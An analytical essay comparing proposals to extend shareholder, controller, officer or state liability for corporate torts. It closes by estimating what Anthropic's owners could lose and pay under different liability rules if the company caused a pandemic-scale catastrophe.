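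Grundfest's argument works only if there are enough investors beyond the courts' reach to hold nearly all the shares of dangerous companies, and if they can do so cheaply. Hansmann and Kraakman's proposal needs only a large core of shareholders who can pay, but it also needs Congress to pass ownership rules and keep closing the gaps investors find. Neither side estimated how much money would move. If a statute made shareholders liable and did nothing else, Grundfest's argument would be the stronger one.

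LoPucki returned to the problem of foreign owners in 2026 with a proposal that covered only the people who control companies. They would have to accept the authority of American courts before doing business in the United States. The government would exclude anyone who used foreign law to avoid paying, and could impose diplomatic sanctions on countries that protected them. The threat of exclusion is more useful against someone who runs a business than against a German company that owns only shares.

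### Which court, and whose law?

A court needs personal jurisdiction, meaning authority over a defendant, before it can order that defendant to pay. In a 2016 post on Columbia Law School's blog, Verity Winship explained that American courts have this authority only over defendants who have contacts with the court's territory, usually a single state. A listed company's shareholders may live in all fifty states and have no connection, apart from their shares, with the place where the company caused harm.

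In *Unlimited Shareholder Liability Through a Procedural Lens*, Alexander (1992) argued that a state could not adopt unlimited shareholder liability on its own. Hansmann and Kraakman discuss this argument using an imagined chemical disaster in Illinois, whose victims want to collect from a Massachusetts shareholder of a Delaware company. In Alexander's view, the Constitution would not let an Illinois court order this shareholder to pay, because small shareholders do not control what the company does in Illinois. Alexander also argued that Illinois would have to apply Delaware's law on shareholder liability, under the doctrine that the state of incorporation governs a company's internal affairs.

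Hansmann and Kraakman answer with a second example, in which a Massachusetts widower puts all his savings into Flexxon, a Delaware oil company worth $30 billion. Flexxon spills oil on the Mississippi, and an Illinois court awards $40 billion against it. Everyone agrees that Illinois can wipe out the widower's savings, although he has never had anything to do with the state. Hansmann and Kraakman find it arbitrary that the same court could not collect $50,000 from a rich investor who knew that her company was neglecting safety. But the widower loses only what he invested, while Alexander's objection concerns a court ordering shareholders to hand over more than that.

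In *Shaffer v. Heitner* (1977), the Supreme Court held that Delaware could not hear a suit against people merely because they owned stock in a Delaware company. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that the stock in that case was unrelated to the claim, whereas under their rule it would be the reason the shareholder owed money. In 1980 the Court held that Oklahoma could not hear a suit against a New York car dealer over an accident in Oklahoma. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that shareholders, unlike the dealer, own the business that did the damage, and that the company would defend the case for them. A shareholder could dispute only whether they had held the shares on the liability date.

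Both sides of the choice-of-law debate rely on the Restatement, an influential summary of American case law. Under it, the law of the state of incorporation governs shareholders' liability for "corporate debts", but it is unclear whether these include tort damages. Hansmann and Kraakman think they should not, because if they did, Delaware could attract companies by capping every tort claim at $5,000, at the expense of victims in other states.

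The best precedents for Hansmann and Kraakman's view are two cases in which the Supreme Court let California apply its unlimited liability rule to shareholders of companies incorporated elsewhere. In the later case, decided in 1914, the Court held shareholders liable even though the company's charter expressly said they would owe nothing. Alexander replied that those shareholders had accepted California's law by agreeing to do business there. Someone who buys a few shares on an exchange makes no such agreement. Hansmann and Kraakman admit that the law is unsettled.

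Victims could avoid the jurisdiction problem by suing shareholders in their home states, but this would require lawsuits all over the country, and some courts might still apply Delaware law. States with double liability eventually avoided much of this through a procedure that Hansmann and Kraakman describe, the creditors' bill, which produced one judgment against all the shareholders. Courts in other states had to accept that judgment, and shareholders could raise only personal defenses, such as how many shares they had owned. In *Converse v. Hamilton* (1912), the Supreme Court required Wisconsin to honor such an assessment from Minnesota. However, the failed company had been formed in Minnesota, so the case is weaker support for a state pursuing the shareholders of another state's company.

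A federal statute would remove most of these obstacles. It would override any state law that protects shareholders, and Congress can let a federal court count a defendant's connections with the whole country. Alexander described a statute that she thought would be constitutional and would fit well with other reforms of mass tort lawsuits. Hansmann and Kraakman agreed that a federal statute was the better course, but said states could experiment in the meantime.

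### Jurisdiction rulings since 1992

Later Supreme Court decisions have made Alexander's distinction between state and federal law more important. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), the Court held that a state's jurisdiction must rest on what the defendant did in relation to that state, not merely on where the injured person lives. In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), it held that California courts could not hear a suit against the German carmaker over events in Argentina, although a Daimler subsidiary sold many cars in California. Neither case involved shareholders who owed money because of their shares, but both make it harder to attribute a company's activities to a passive investor.

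Two other rulings were more generous to plaintiffs. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the Court let states hear claims about cars that Ford had first sold elsewhere, because Ford did extensive business in those states. *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023) allowed Pennsylvania to require companies that register there to accept lawsuits over events anywhere. A state might try to extend this rule to shareholders by treating the purchase of a registered company's shares as consent to be sued there. That would be a large step, because shareholders do not themselves register with the state. Justice Samuel Alito, who cast the deciding vote in *Mallory*, also suspected that laws like Pennsylvania's interfere unconstitutionally with interstate commerce.

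In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution limits federal courts' jurisdiction over foreign defendants less strictly than state courts'. This gives Congress more freedom to let plaintiffs sue foreigners in federal court. The Court upheld a statute that treated the organization's own conduct as consent to lawsuits by American victims of terrorism. Congress could argue that buying shares in an American company is a sufficient link to the United States. But the Court relied partly on the government's foreign policy interests and did not decide how far Congress could go. Even a valid American judgment would not oblige a German court to seize property in Germany.

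### Is a small debt worth collecting?

The law professor David Leebron agreed with much of the case against limited liability, but thought collecting from thousands of small shareholders would almost always cost more than it was worth. Investors would expect this and largely ignore the liability. LoPucki warns that a pro rata rule might require hundreds of thousands of lawsuits against the shareholders of one large company.

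Leebron's objection is strongest when the damages only slightly exceed what the company can pay. Suppose a company worth $20 billion causes excess damages of $2 billion. Someone with $2,000 of its stock owes $200, which is not worth pursuing if a lawsuit costs $500. If the excess damages are $100 billion, the same person owes $10,000.

Hansmann and Kraakman reply that bankruptcy trustees already collect debts from thousands of a failed company's customers. Courts could charge the cost of collection to any shareholder who contested the bill and lost, and trustees could sell the smallest claims to collection agencies. Above all, wealthy institutions owned much of the stock. A 1990 study estimated that they held 45 percent of all American shares and 48 percent of the shares in the 1,000 largest companies. If these institutions had paid in full and other shareholders had paid nothing, victims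 would have received a little under half of the excess damages, close to the 52 percent that receivers once collected from bank shareholders.

But if small investors never had to pay, a risky share would be worth more to them than to an institution, so they would have a reason to buy from institutions. This is the trade Grundfest described, with small investors in place of foreign ones. Hansmann and Kraakman recognized that poor collection could drive wealthy investors out of risky industries, so they need a system that also collects from most small shareholders.

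*The Death of Liability* adds that one disaster might require several rounds of collection, because once a company is insolvent, every further accident increases the excess damages. If one of its trucks then hit a pedestrian, the managers would have to announce a new liability date, and tens of thousands of shareholders might each owe a few cents. A practical statute would need to combine such claims or ignore the small ones.

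### Brokers, index funds and foreign states

Most shares in listed American companies are now registered to Cede & Co., which holds them for the central securities depository, while brokers keep the records of the real owners. Hansmann and Kraakman noted that the law would have to specify whether the broker or the customer was liable. If customers were liable, brokers could collect much of the money. They already know who owned each share on a given day, pay out dividends and report them to the tax authorities. A statute could make them deduct the assessment from customers' accounts, so collecting a $200 debt would not require a lawsuit. Customers who had closed their accounts would be harder to reach, and some investors would move to foreign brokers.

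Index funds, which buy every share in a market index, also make collection easier than it was in 1991. The funds of three managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, own around a fifth of the typical large American company, so a court could collect from these funds with a few claims. Index funds are also slow to take part in Grundfest's trade, because they cannot sell a dangerous company's shares and still hold the whole index. But they could persuade the index's publisher to leave the company out, or replace the shares with a contract that pays the same return.

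In 1996 LoPucki predicted that funds would avoid liability by changing their records to make their investors the direct owners of the shares. A claim for $100 million against a fund with 10 million investors would then become 10 million claims averaging $10 each. Congress could prevent this by making the fund liable however it kept its records. Investors might still try to withdraw their money before the fund paid. To be fair to those who stayed, the fund would have to lower the value of its units as soon as it expected a claim.

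Federal law protects a worker's pension even from people whom the worker has personally injured, and LoPucki thought it would be odd to take the same money because of a company's tort. But if pension funds were exempt, they would become ideal owners of dangerous companies. Hansmann and Kraakman intended courts to collect from the fund itself, which would require Congress to change the law.

Foreign investors held about $17 trillion of American shares in June 2024, according to the U.S. Treasury. Unlike the German company in Grundfest's trade, many of them own other property in the United States that a court could seize. Funds owned by foreign states are among the richest of these investors, but they have special legal protection. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 lets American courts hear claims over a state's commercial activities but makes the state's property harder to seize,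 especially property that a central bank holds for itself. Norway's central bank manages that country's large oil fund. Congress could require state funds to give up this protection before buying shares in hazardous industries. A fund that wanted to keep investing in the United States would have good reason to pay, although an American government might hesitate to press an ally for the money.

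## Later designs: who should pay, how much and when

Critics of the 1991 rule pointed out that a listed company has too many shareholders to sue one by one, that many live abroad, and that none can tell in advance how much they might owe. Later proposals try to avoid these practical problems by changing who pays, the most they can owe, what triggers payment, or how the money is collected.

### Extra liability for bank shareholders

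The 2008 financial crisis revived interest in double liability. Governments rescued large banks, which gave shareholders and lenders reason to expect another rescue and worry less about risk.

Salter and colleagues would restore extended liability at banks with government-insured deposits. When a bank closed with debts it could not pay, its shareholders would cover some or all of the shortfall in proportion to their shares. They do not choose between double, triple and unlimited liability, and note that a bank could attach the extra liability only to its voting shares. The deposit insurer would be the natural party to collect the money. If the liability arose under state law, Congress would first have to repeal the provision that makes the insurer waive its claims.

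Deposit insurance weakens the objection that extra liability makes depositors less watchful, since insured depositors have little reason to watch their bank. Other critics feared that bank shares would become hard to trade and that rich investors would avoid them. Salter and colleagues reply with evidence from Britain and Ireland. When the Ulster Banking Company gave up unlimited liability in 1883, trading in its shares did not increase, and a study of nine other conversions reached a similar conclusion. People with little property did not come to dominate the shareholders of British banks, although the Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot had predicted they would. Salter and colleagues concede that liability cannot prevent shocks that start outside the banks.

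In 2012 the legal scholar Peter Conti-Brown proposed a choice of two rules for the shareholders of each systemically important institution, meaning a bank or other financial company whose failure could bring down the financial system. As Romano and colleagues describe the plan, the company could hold capital of 15 to 20 percent, or its shareholders could accept unlimited liability for the cost of any government rescue. Conti-Brown expected investors to protect themselves with a "shareholder liability swap", a contract whose seller would pay whatever the shareholder owed after a rescue. Regulators could also watch the price of these swaps for signs that a company was in danger.

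Romano and colleagues object that politicians decide how much to spend on a rescue, so neither shareholders nor the sellers of swaps could estimate the bill. Suppose a swap costs $1.60 a year for each share. If the shareholder's bill is fixed at $160, this price implies that the chance of a rescue is about 1 percent. If the bill has no limit, the same price could mean a 1 percent chance of owing $160 or a 0.1 percent chance of owing $1,600.

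### A bill set by formula

Romano and colleagues would therefore fix the sum in advance. They cannot use par value, since an Apple share that traded at $193.34 in August 2019 had a par value of $0.00001. Instead they take the average share price, *P*, over a year that ends one month before the failure, so that the price collapse that usually comes just before a failure has little effect on the amount owed. They then increase this figure using DebtRank, *D*, an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the fraction of the financial system, by value, that the company's failure would damage. Shareholders owe *P(1 + D)* per share, so if the average price is $100 and *D* is 0.6, they owe $160 per share.

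The article is inconsistent about how much shareholders would owe. Its formula, *P(1 + D)*, gives between one and two times the average share price, but one description of the rule sets the maximum at the share price itself. In another example, shareholders owe five times as much per dollar invested at a bank with a DebtRank of 0.5 as at a bank with 0.1. That would be true if shareholders owed *P × D* per share, but under *P(1 + D)* they would owe only 36 percent more at the first bank. The two versions would agree if the $160 included the $100 already invested, but elsewhere the article treats the whole $160 as money the shareholder still has to pay. For a bank with a low DebtRank, *P(1 + D)* roughly doubles what shareholders can lose, while *P × D* adds almost nothing.

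Shareholders would have to pay if the company went into bankruptcy or the government's special liquidation procedure, or if it received public aid above a small threshold. No one would have to prove that the shareholders had been careless. Everyone who had held shares during the previous twelve months would owe part of the bill, in proportion to how long they had held them. Selling at the last minute would achieve little, because an investor who had owned a share all year and sold it a week before the failure would still owe about $157 of the $160.

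Twelve months may be too short, however. Romano and colleagues argue that banks fail because of decisions made over a long period, and cite the film *The Big Short*, in which a fund manager discovers the problems in the housing market more than two years before the crisis. A bank shareholder who made the same discovery could have sold immediately and owed nothing.

Shareholders could reduce their bill by having the company hold more capital than regulators require. If the requirement were 8 percent, capital of 12 percent would halve the bill and capital of 16 percent would remove it. Congress had offered large state banks a similar exchange in 1864. The discount also answers Grundfest's earlier objection that companies would replace shares with debt to escape the liability.

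The deposit insurer or the Treasury would collect the money. Where a mutual fund held the shares, both the fund and the firm managing it would be liable, because the fund has the money and the manager has the expertise to monitor the bank. Shareholders could not avoid liability by using a shell company. If a rich investor put shares in the name of someone with no assets, that person could report the arrangement, and the investor would then owe three times the normal bill. If the normal bill were $160, the investor would owe $480, of which the informer would receive $320. For foreign investors, Romano and colleagues rely on the growth of international arbitration, which is a weak answer because arbitration normally requires both sides to have agreed to it.

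Romano and colleagues reject unlimited liability partly because tort law does not cover most of the harm from a bank failure. Suppose a bank fails and cannot repay a carmaker, which then cancels orders and bankrupts a supplier. The supplier's loss is purely financial, and courts rarely award damages for such losses. They also argue that full liability would lead owners to close some useful companies. In their example, a company is equally likely to survive or fail. If it survives, its owners gain 70 and other people gain 40. If it fails, it does harm of 100. Society gains 5 on average, but owners who had to pay for all the harm would lose 15 on average and would shut the company down. This argument depends on the benefits to other people being large, and a subsidy could also keep such a company open.

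Because shareholders' liability has a fixed limit, Romano and colleagues expect insurers to sell cover for it and to monitor the banks closely. But large banks tend to get into trouble together, and their insurers may get into trouble with them. Simkovic (2018), in *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown*, points out that several insurers that had taken on mortgage risks, including AIG, needed federal support in the 2008 crisis. If the insurers couldn't pay, shareholders would owe the money themselves, as Romano and colleagues acknowledge.

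The change would also lower the price of existing shares. Romano and colleagues would compensate shareholders through an auction in which each company stated the smallest payment it would accept. Every company would receive the amount of the lowest bid, and the lowest bidder would receive 50% more. Safe companies would benefit, but shareholders of the riskiest companies would lose the most and recover only a small part of their loss.

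### Liability for the people in control

Most shareholders of a large bank have no say in its lending. In 2019 Charles Goodhart and Rosa Lastra proposed extra liability only for top managers and shareholders who could influence decisions. Anyone with more than 5 percent of the shares would owe up to twice the par value of their shares. Investors with 2 to 5 percent could choose between owing up to par value and giving up their votes. Romano and colleagues object that investors would stop buying just below the threshold. If many gave up their votes instead, the few large shareholders who remained would have too much power.

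LoPucki would apply the same principle to the whole economy. A federal statute would make the people who control a company liable without limit. Victims could usually collect through a single lawsuit, instead of the thousands a pro rata rule might require. Anyone who left a judgment unpaid, including a controller who lived abroad, could no longer do business in the United States. LoPucki argues the change could make the economy more efficient and reduce human suffering.

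Controller liability would work best at a company whose founder or parent clearly runs it and has substantial assets outside it. A listed company with thousands of small shareholders may have no controlling owner to sue. Glynn (2004), in *Beyond "Unlimiting" Shareholder Liability*, raised a related objection to an earlier proposal by the law professor Nina Mendelson, which would have made every shareholder able to control a company liable for its torts. Glynn expected investors to reduce their stakes until they no longer qualified, or to exchange shares for loans that gave them similar powers. Managers would then face less supervision from large shareholders. LoPucki's rule would be harder to escape through loans because it would also cover people who control a company by means other than shares. But investors and lenders would find it harder to predict whether a court would hold them liable.

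Glynn proposed making the highest-ranking officers pay. The chief executive would be liable for any tort the company committed during their time in office, even if they had personally done nothing wrong. A division head with final authority over part of the business would be liable for torts in that part, as would anyone else who actually did an officer's job. Ordinary directors and shareholders would owe nothing. Each liable officer could owe all the unpaid damages, up to the point of personal bankruptcy.

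Glynn did not expect officers to pay often, because they would protect their own property by insisting that the company buy insurance, keep enough capital and spend money on safety. Officers are easy to identify, and a company couldn't avoid the rule by appointing a penniless stand-in as chief executive, because whoever really ran the business would still be liable. Glynn thought courts could introduce the rule without a statute by extending the doctrine that makes employers pay for their employees' torts. That would be a large step, since courts generally treat the company, not its chief executive, as the employer.

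The usual objection to making officers personally liable, which Hansmann and Kraakman shared, is that they would resign or become too cautious. Glynn replies that stock options reward executives for taking risks, and that many leave before the harm appears. One study found that turnover among chief executives rose by 53 percent between 1995 and 2001. Glynn also notes that oil imports kept growing after the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which included criminal penalties. The amount of oil spilled in American waters fell by 81 percent over the same period, but the act also required tankers to have double hulls, so the fall does not show how officers respond to personal liability.

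The threat to an officer is also limited, by the officer's wealth. Suppose a chief executive with $50 million runs a company with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster it cannot pay for. The executive's expected loss is $50,000 a year whether the unpaid damages would be $100 million or $10 billion. Fear of ruin may make the threat more effective than an expected loss of that size would be on its own. If no insurer would cover such a risk but lawmakers thought the activity worth preserving, Glynn would have them subsidize it or cap the damages.

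### A charge for limited liability

Simkovic thinks that the difficulty of collecting from shareholders limits what unlimited liability can achieve, but that critics exaggerate this difficulty. Governments already share information about investors to stop tax evasion and the financing of terrorism, and the United States and the European Union have forced tax havens to reveal who owns accounts there. If a pro rata rule also covered lenders and holders of warrants, investors would find it harder to avoid the rule by replacing shares with other investments. But investors who could not insure against a poorly understood risk would lose the protection that limited liability gives them.

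Simkovic would therefore let companies keep limited liability if they paid for it. The charge would be a percentage of revenue or spending, whichever was greater, so that a company with no sales yet would still pay. If a company refused, its investors would owe their proportionate share of any excess damages. Passive investors who disagreed could buy limited liability for their own holdings by paying their share of the charge.

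Regulators would adjust the price of limited liability for each industry according to how many companies paid it. If 90 of 100 chemical companies paid but only 10 of 100 software companies did, regulators would infer that chemical companies saw more danger in their own work. They would then raise the price for chemical companies and lower it for software companies. When around half of the companies in an industry paid, the price would roughly match what limited liability was worth to them. Simkovic would aim for more than half if investors were very averse to risk.

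The suggested starting price is at least 4 to 5 percent of revenue, based on an estimate that cigarettes, unsafe vehicles, workplace accidents and workplace cancers cost society about $897 billion a year, or 4 to 5 percent of national income. That estimate is a poor guide to the right price. It includes harm by companies that could have paid for it, so limited liability was not always the reason victims went uncompensated. Companies' revenues also add up to much more than national income, because one company's sales are often another's costs. If every company paid 4 to 5 percent of revenue, the government would collect considerably more than the estimated harm.

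A charge of this kind would discourage investment in dangerous industries, but it would do less to make each company careful. The charge would depend on the industry, so a chemical company that installed a better valve would pay the same as a competitor that did not, unless it persuaded regulators to put it in a safer group. Its shareholders would still have limited liability, so they could lose no more in a disaster than they can today. The money would go to the government, not directly to victims. Owners with no other property could choose unlimited liability instead, because they have nothing for victims to take. Simkovic assumes that investors' wealth differs little between industries, which is doubtful if hazardous industries attract small companies whose owners want to escape liability, as Ringleb and Wiggins believed.

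### Sending the bill to the state

In *Incorporating Responsibility*, Verstein (2024) proposes leaving shareholders' liability unchanged and making states pay the unpaid tort debts of companies they incorporated. If a Delaware company went bankrupt owing $1 million to people it had injured, Delaware would pay them. Verstein's main example is John Walkovszky, who was badly injured by a New York taxi. The taxi's owner had divided twenty cabs among ten companies and withdrawn the companies' income. A court held that the companies' lack of assets was not enough reason to let Walkovszky collect from the owner.

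States earn fees from the companies they charter, but they do not pay for the harm those companies leave uncompensated. Delaware makes about $2 billion a year from this business. Verstein expects that states would behave differently if they had to pay. They might raise their fees, require companies to insure or have their risks audited every year, or make shareholders contribute more. A similar rule already applies to space launches. Under a treaty that 98 countries have ratified, a country must pay for damage on the ground from objects launched from its territory, even if a private company owns them.

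Taxpayers would bear the cost of accidents they did not cause and could not prevent. Verstein answers that they also benefit from the fees, and that a $1 billion bill would cost Delaware about $1,000 per resident, half its fee revenue per resident in 2022. Most insolvent companies are small, so ordinary claims would be affordable. A $100 billion bill, however, would cost nearly $100,000 per resident and use up fifty years of fees. A small state could then have the same weak incentives as a judgment-proof company. It could collect fees from dangerous companies for decades and be unable to pay when one of them caused a disaster. Private plaintiffs also cannot normally sue an American state for damages without its consent, and no American state would be liable for a company incorporated in the Cayman Islands.

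### What each design gives up

Suppose a listed company worth $10 billion, with revenue of $20 billion a year, does $50 billion of damage and leaves $40 billion unpaid. Under the 1991 rule, its shareholders would owe the full $40 billion. If lawmakers extended the formula of Romano and colleagues to this company with a multiplier of 0.5, shareholders would owe $15 billion, or $5 billion under the narrower version. Five officers with $200 million between them could pay half of 1 percent of the shortfall. A controlling founder with another $20 billion could pay half the shortfall, but without a controller there might be nobody to pay. Under Simkovic's plan, the company would have paid $800 million to $1 billion a year beforehand, and its shareholders would owe nothing more. Under Verstein's plan, Delaware would owe twenty years of fees.

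Making officers or controllers liable largely solves the problem of dispersed shareholders, because victims need to sue only a few people. It also reduces the problem of foreign shareholders, since most officers of American companies live within reach of American courts, and LoPucki would exclude foreign controllers who refused to pay. But a few people may have too little money to pay victims in full, however strong their reasons to be careful. Simkovic and Verstein avoid suing shareholders in most cases, but only by adding little or nothing to what those shareholders already stand to lose.

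Only a formula or an advance charge makes the sum predictable for investors, because under both, what they pay doesn't depend on how much harm the company does. Under the larger version of the formula, owners of the company in the example could lose $25 billion in total, including their investment, and a disaster ten times as large would cost them no more. That limit matters less if $25 billion is enough to make every worthwhile precaution profitable for the owners. It may not be enough for rare disasters, in which case the multiplier would have to be much larger than Romano and colleagues propose.

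| Design | Who pays | Most they owe | What triggers payment | Collection | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salter and colleagues | Shareholders of insured banks | Some or all unpaid debts; no multiple chosen | The bank closes insolvent | Assessment in proportion to shares | Dispersed and foreign shareholders remain hard to reach |
| Conti-Brown | Shareholders of large financial companies that choose not to hold more capital | The whole cost of a rescue | A government rescue | Government recovers its costs from shareholders | Nobody can estimate the bill |
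| Romano and colleagues | Everyone who held shares in the last year, and fund managers | One to two times the average share price, or less on a narrower reading | Bankruptcy, liquidation or public aid | Deposit insurer or Treasury | Harm above the cap adds no incentive |
| LoPucki | People who control the company | No limit | A judgment against the controllers | Usually one lawsuit, backed by exclusion from American business | Some companies have no clear controller |
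| Glynn | Highest-ranking officers | All unpaid tort damages, up to personal bankruptcy | A tort during their time in office that the company cannot pay for | Lawsuit against a few named people | Officers cannot pay for a large disaster |
| Simkovic | Companies that want limited liability | A percentage of revenue or spending | Choosing limited liability | Charge paid to the government | Little reward for one company's precautions |
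| Verstein | The state of incorporation | All unpaid tort debts | The company cannot pay its victims | State treasury | Taxpayers bear the loss, and a small state may be unable to pay |

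## What extended liability could add to the stakes of AI companies' owners

Two recent proposals for AI catastrophes would charge AI developers but not their passive shareholders. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) proposes that when a leading AI company causes a catastrophe it cannot pay for, the other leading AI companies should cover the rest. The proposal is based on state guaranty associations, through which American insurers pay the customers of a bankrupt insurer. Each company would pay according to how risky it was, under a formula that might use its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

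If the unpaid damages were 100 and the three other companies had risk scores of 5, 3 and 2, they would pay 50, 30 and 20. The company with a score of 5 could reduce its bill to 37.5 by lowering its score to 3. But computing power and revenue measure a company's size better than its care, so a developer that tested its models thoroughly would pay as much as a careless one of the same size.

Friedman expects the companies to watch one another, share safety tools and perhaps set up a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done. A rival's engineers can judge an AI model much better than a small shareholder can. But rivals cannot order a competitor to delay a release, so the companies would need safety agreements, which Friedman suggests exempting from antitrust law. The rule would not increase what the owners of the company at fault could lose, because in its simplest version the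 rivals pay only after that company has run out of money. Friedman considers letting the rivals pay sooner, for example to save a company close to a safety breakthrough. Its owners would then lose less than they do today, unless the company had to repay the money.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The bill defines such harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure or more than $1 billion in property damage. Victims could collect full damages from any developer that contributed to the model, such as the company that trained it or one that later modified it. That developer could then recover the other developers' portions from them.

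The bill expressly excludes a "passive investor", but its definition of a developer includes anyone who controls one through day-to-day authority over the training or release of models. A court could read this as making the founders who run an AI company personally liable for everything, while a pension fund that owned more of the stock would owe nothing. The bill is therefore closer to LoPucki's liability for controllers than to the pro rata rule of 1991.

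A companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would treat advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which has similar thresholds for "critical harm", would instead protect developers that had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

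Shareholders' liability for excess damages matters only if a court first holds the company liable. Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, victims would have to prove negligence. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, add that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider enormous damages unfair. The calculations below assume that the company is liable for all the harm.

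### How much of a $16 trillion disaster would owners bear?

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. The closing price on the first day of trading valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. To illustrate the harm AI could cause, Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion and warns that someone might use AI to release a worse virus.

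The table shows what Anthropic's owners would lose if the company caused a disaster of that size. For double and triple liability, it assumes that shareholders pay 52 percent of what they owe, as the shareholders of failed national banks did.

| Rule | Shareholders owe | Shareholders pay | Owners' total loss, with their investment | Portion of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single liability | Nothing | Nothing | $1.75 trillion | 11% |
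| Double liability on a par value of one cent | $0.13 billion | $0.07 billion | $1.75 trillion | 11% |
| Double liability on paid-in capital | $258 billion | $134 billion | $1.88 trillion | 12% |
| Double liability on market value | $1.75 trillion | $0.91 trillion | $2.66 trillion | 17% |
| Triple liability on market value | $3.50 trillion | $1.82 trillion | $3.57 trillion | 22% |
| Unlimited liability, if everyone could pay | $14.25 trillion | $14.25 trillion | $16 trillion | 100% |

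At a collection rate of 52 percent, shareholders would have to owe nearly sixteen times the company's market value to cover the whole harm.

The old banking rule, liability up to par value, would add no noticeable amount to owners' stakes. The table assumes a par value of one cent a share, which is generous because technology companies incorporated in Delaware often set it at a hundredth of a cent. At that figure, Anthropic's shareholders would together owe about $1.3 million.

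**Paid-in capital** is the money a company has received for its shares, and it is the closest modern equivalent of what par value once measured. Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its public offering (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). It then received about $91.6 billion from the offering and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to seven technology companies (Anthropic 2026), and kept about $117 billion of this after fees and expenses (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The total of $258 billion is only 15 percent of Anthropic's market value, because most of that value comes from investors' expectations of future profits.

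Paid-in capital would also be an awkward basis for dividing liability among shareholders. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that Amazon lent Anthropic money in 2023 and 2024 through notes that convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each. Investors in the public offering paid $83 a share. If each shareholder owed what the company had received for their shares, a new investor could owe forty times as much as Amazon for the same fraction of the company. Charging every share the same amount would come to about $19 a share, nine times what Amazon paid for its cheapest shares.

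Even the 17 percent figure is probably too high, because the $1.75 trillion seems to include shares that do not exist yet. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, reports that Amazon's 1.94 billion shares made up 14.6 percent of the company, which implies about 13.3 billion shares in all. Those shares were worth $1.29 trillion at the first day's closing price of about $97. The rest of the valuation presumably belongs to people with stock options, unconverted notes and other rights to receive shares later. They would lose those rights in a disaster but would not owe an assessment. Double liability would then raise $0.67 trillion, and owners would bear 15 percent of the harm.

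Changes in the share price can affect how much owners stand to lose as much as the liability rule does. In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, or 6 percent of the $16 trillion. By the first day of trading its owners had another $785 billion to lose, almost as much as double liability would collect. A day later the shares closed at $88.91, which reduced the owners' stake by roughly $150 billion.

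The size of the harm is just as uncertain. The $16 trillion figure matches an estimate that the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers published in October 2020. Lost economic output made up $7.6 trillion of it, and most of the rest was the value of lost lives and damaged health. Courts rarely award damages for purely financial losses, so a court that held a company liable for such a pandemic might award closer to $8.5 trillion. Anthropic's equity would cover 21 percent of that, and double liability on market value would raise the share to 31 percent.

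Measuring the disaster by damages rather than harm also brings it within the multiple that Hansmann and Kraakman assumed, which was five times the company's value. A harm of $16 trillion is nine times Anthropic's value, while damages of $8.5 trillion are just under five times.

### What victims could collect from the company

Owners can lose $1.75 trillion, but victims could not collect that much from the company, because much of its market value would disappear once customers left and regulators stopped it from selling its models. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the offering. The offering brought that to about $250 billion, minus anything the company had spent in the meantime. That would cover the damage from a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, an estimated $125 billion according to Friedman, but it is less than 2 percent of $16 trillion.

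Anthropic's suppliers would also have claims. Zinner puts the company's commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure over many years. Suppliers could rent some of that capacity to other customers, so they might claim only a third, or $300 billion. If suppliers and victims shared the $250 billion in proportion to their claims, the victims would receive about $245 billion, because the victims' claims would be so much larger. Under the 1991 proposal's order of payment, the suppliers would take all the cash, and the victims would depend on the shareholders for compensation.

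### What the extra stake would buy in precautions

If Anthropic had a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing the $16 trillion disaster, the expected harm would be $16 billion a year. Its owners would expect to lose $1.75 billion a year under single liability and $2.66 billion under double liability on market value.

The $0.91 billion difference equals about five days of the company's revenue, which Mowshowitz puts at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Owners with double liability would therefore accept somewhat longer testing or a short delay before a release, but they would still refuse most precautions worthwhile for society. A measure that halved the risk would be worth $8 billion a year to society as a whole but only $1.3 billion to the owners.

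### Which of Anthropic's owners could pay?

Under unlimited pro rata liability, a shareholder with a fraction *s* of the shares owes *sE*, where *E* is the excess damages. The shareholder pays the smaller of *sE* and *W*, where *W* is the shareholder's other wealth that a court can reach. Here *E* is $14.25 trillion and there are 13.3 billion shares, so a shareholder would owe about $1,070 per share, or eleven times the share price at the end of the first day.

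The table shows estimates of what the groups with known holdings would owe. The percentages for the other suppliers and the public offering follow from the number of shares sold in November, and the last row is the remainder.

| Owners | Portion of shares | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | $2.1 trillion |
| Google | 13.4% | $1.9 trillion |
| Six other suppliers, for shares bought in November | 1.4% | $0.2 trillion |
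| Buyers in the public offering | 8.4% | $1.2 trillion |
| Founders, employees, investment funds, charities and others | 62% | $8.8 trillion |

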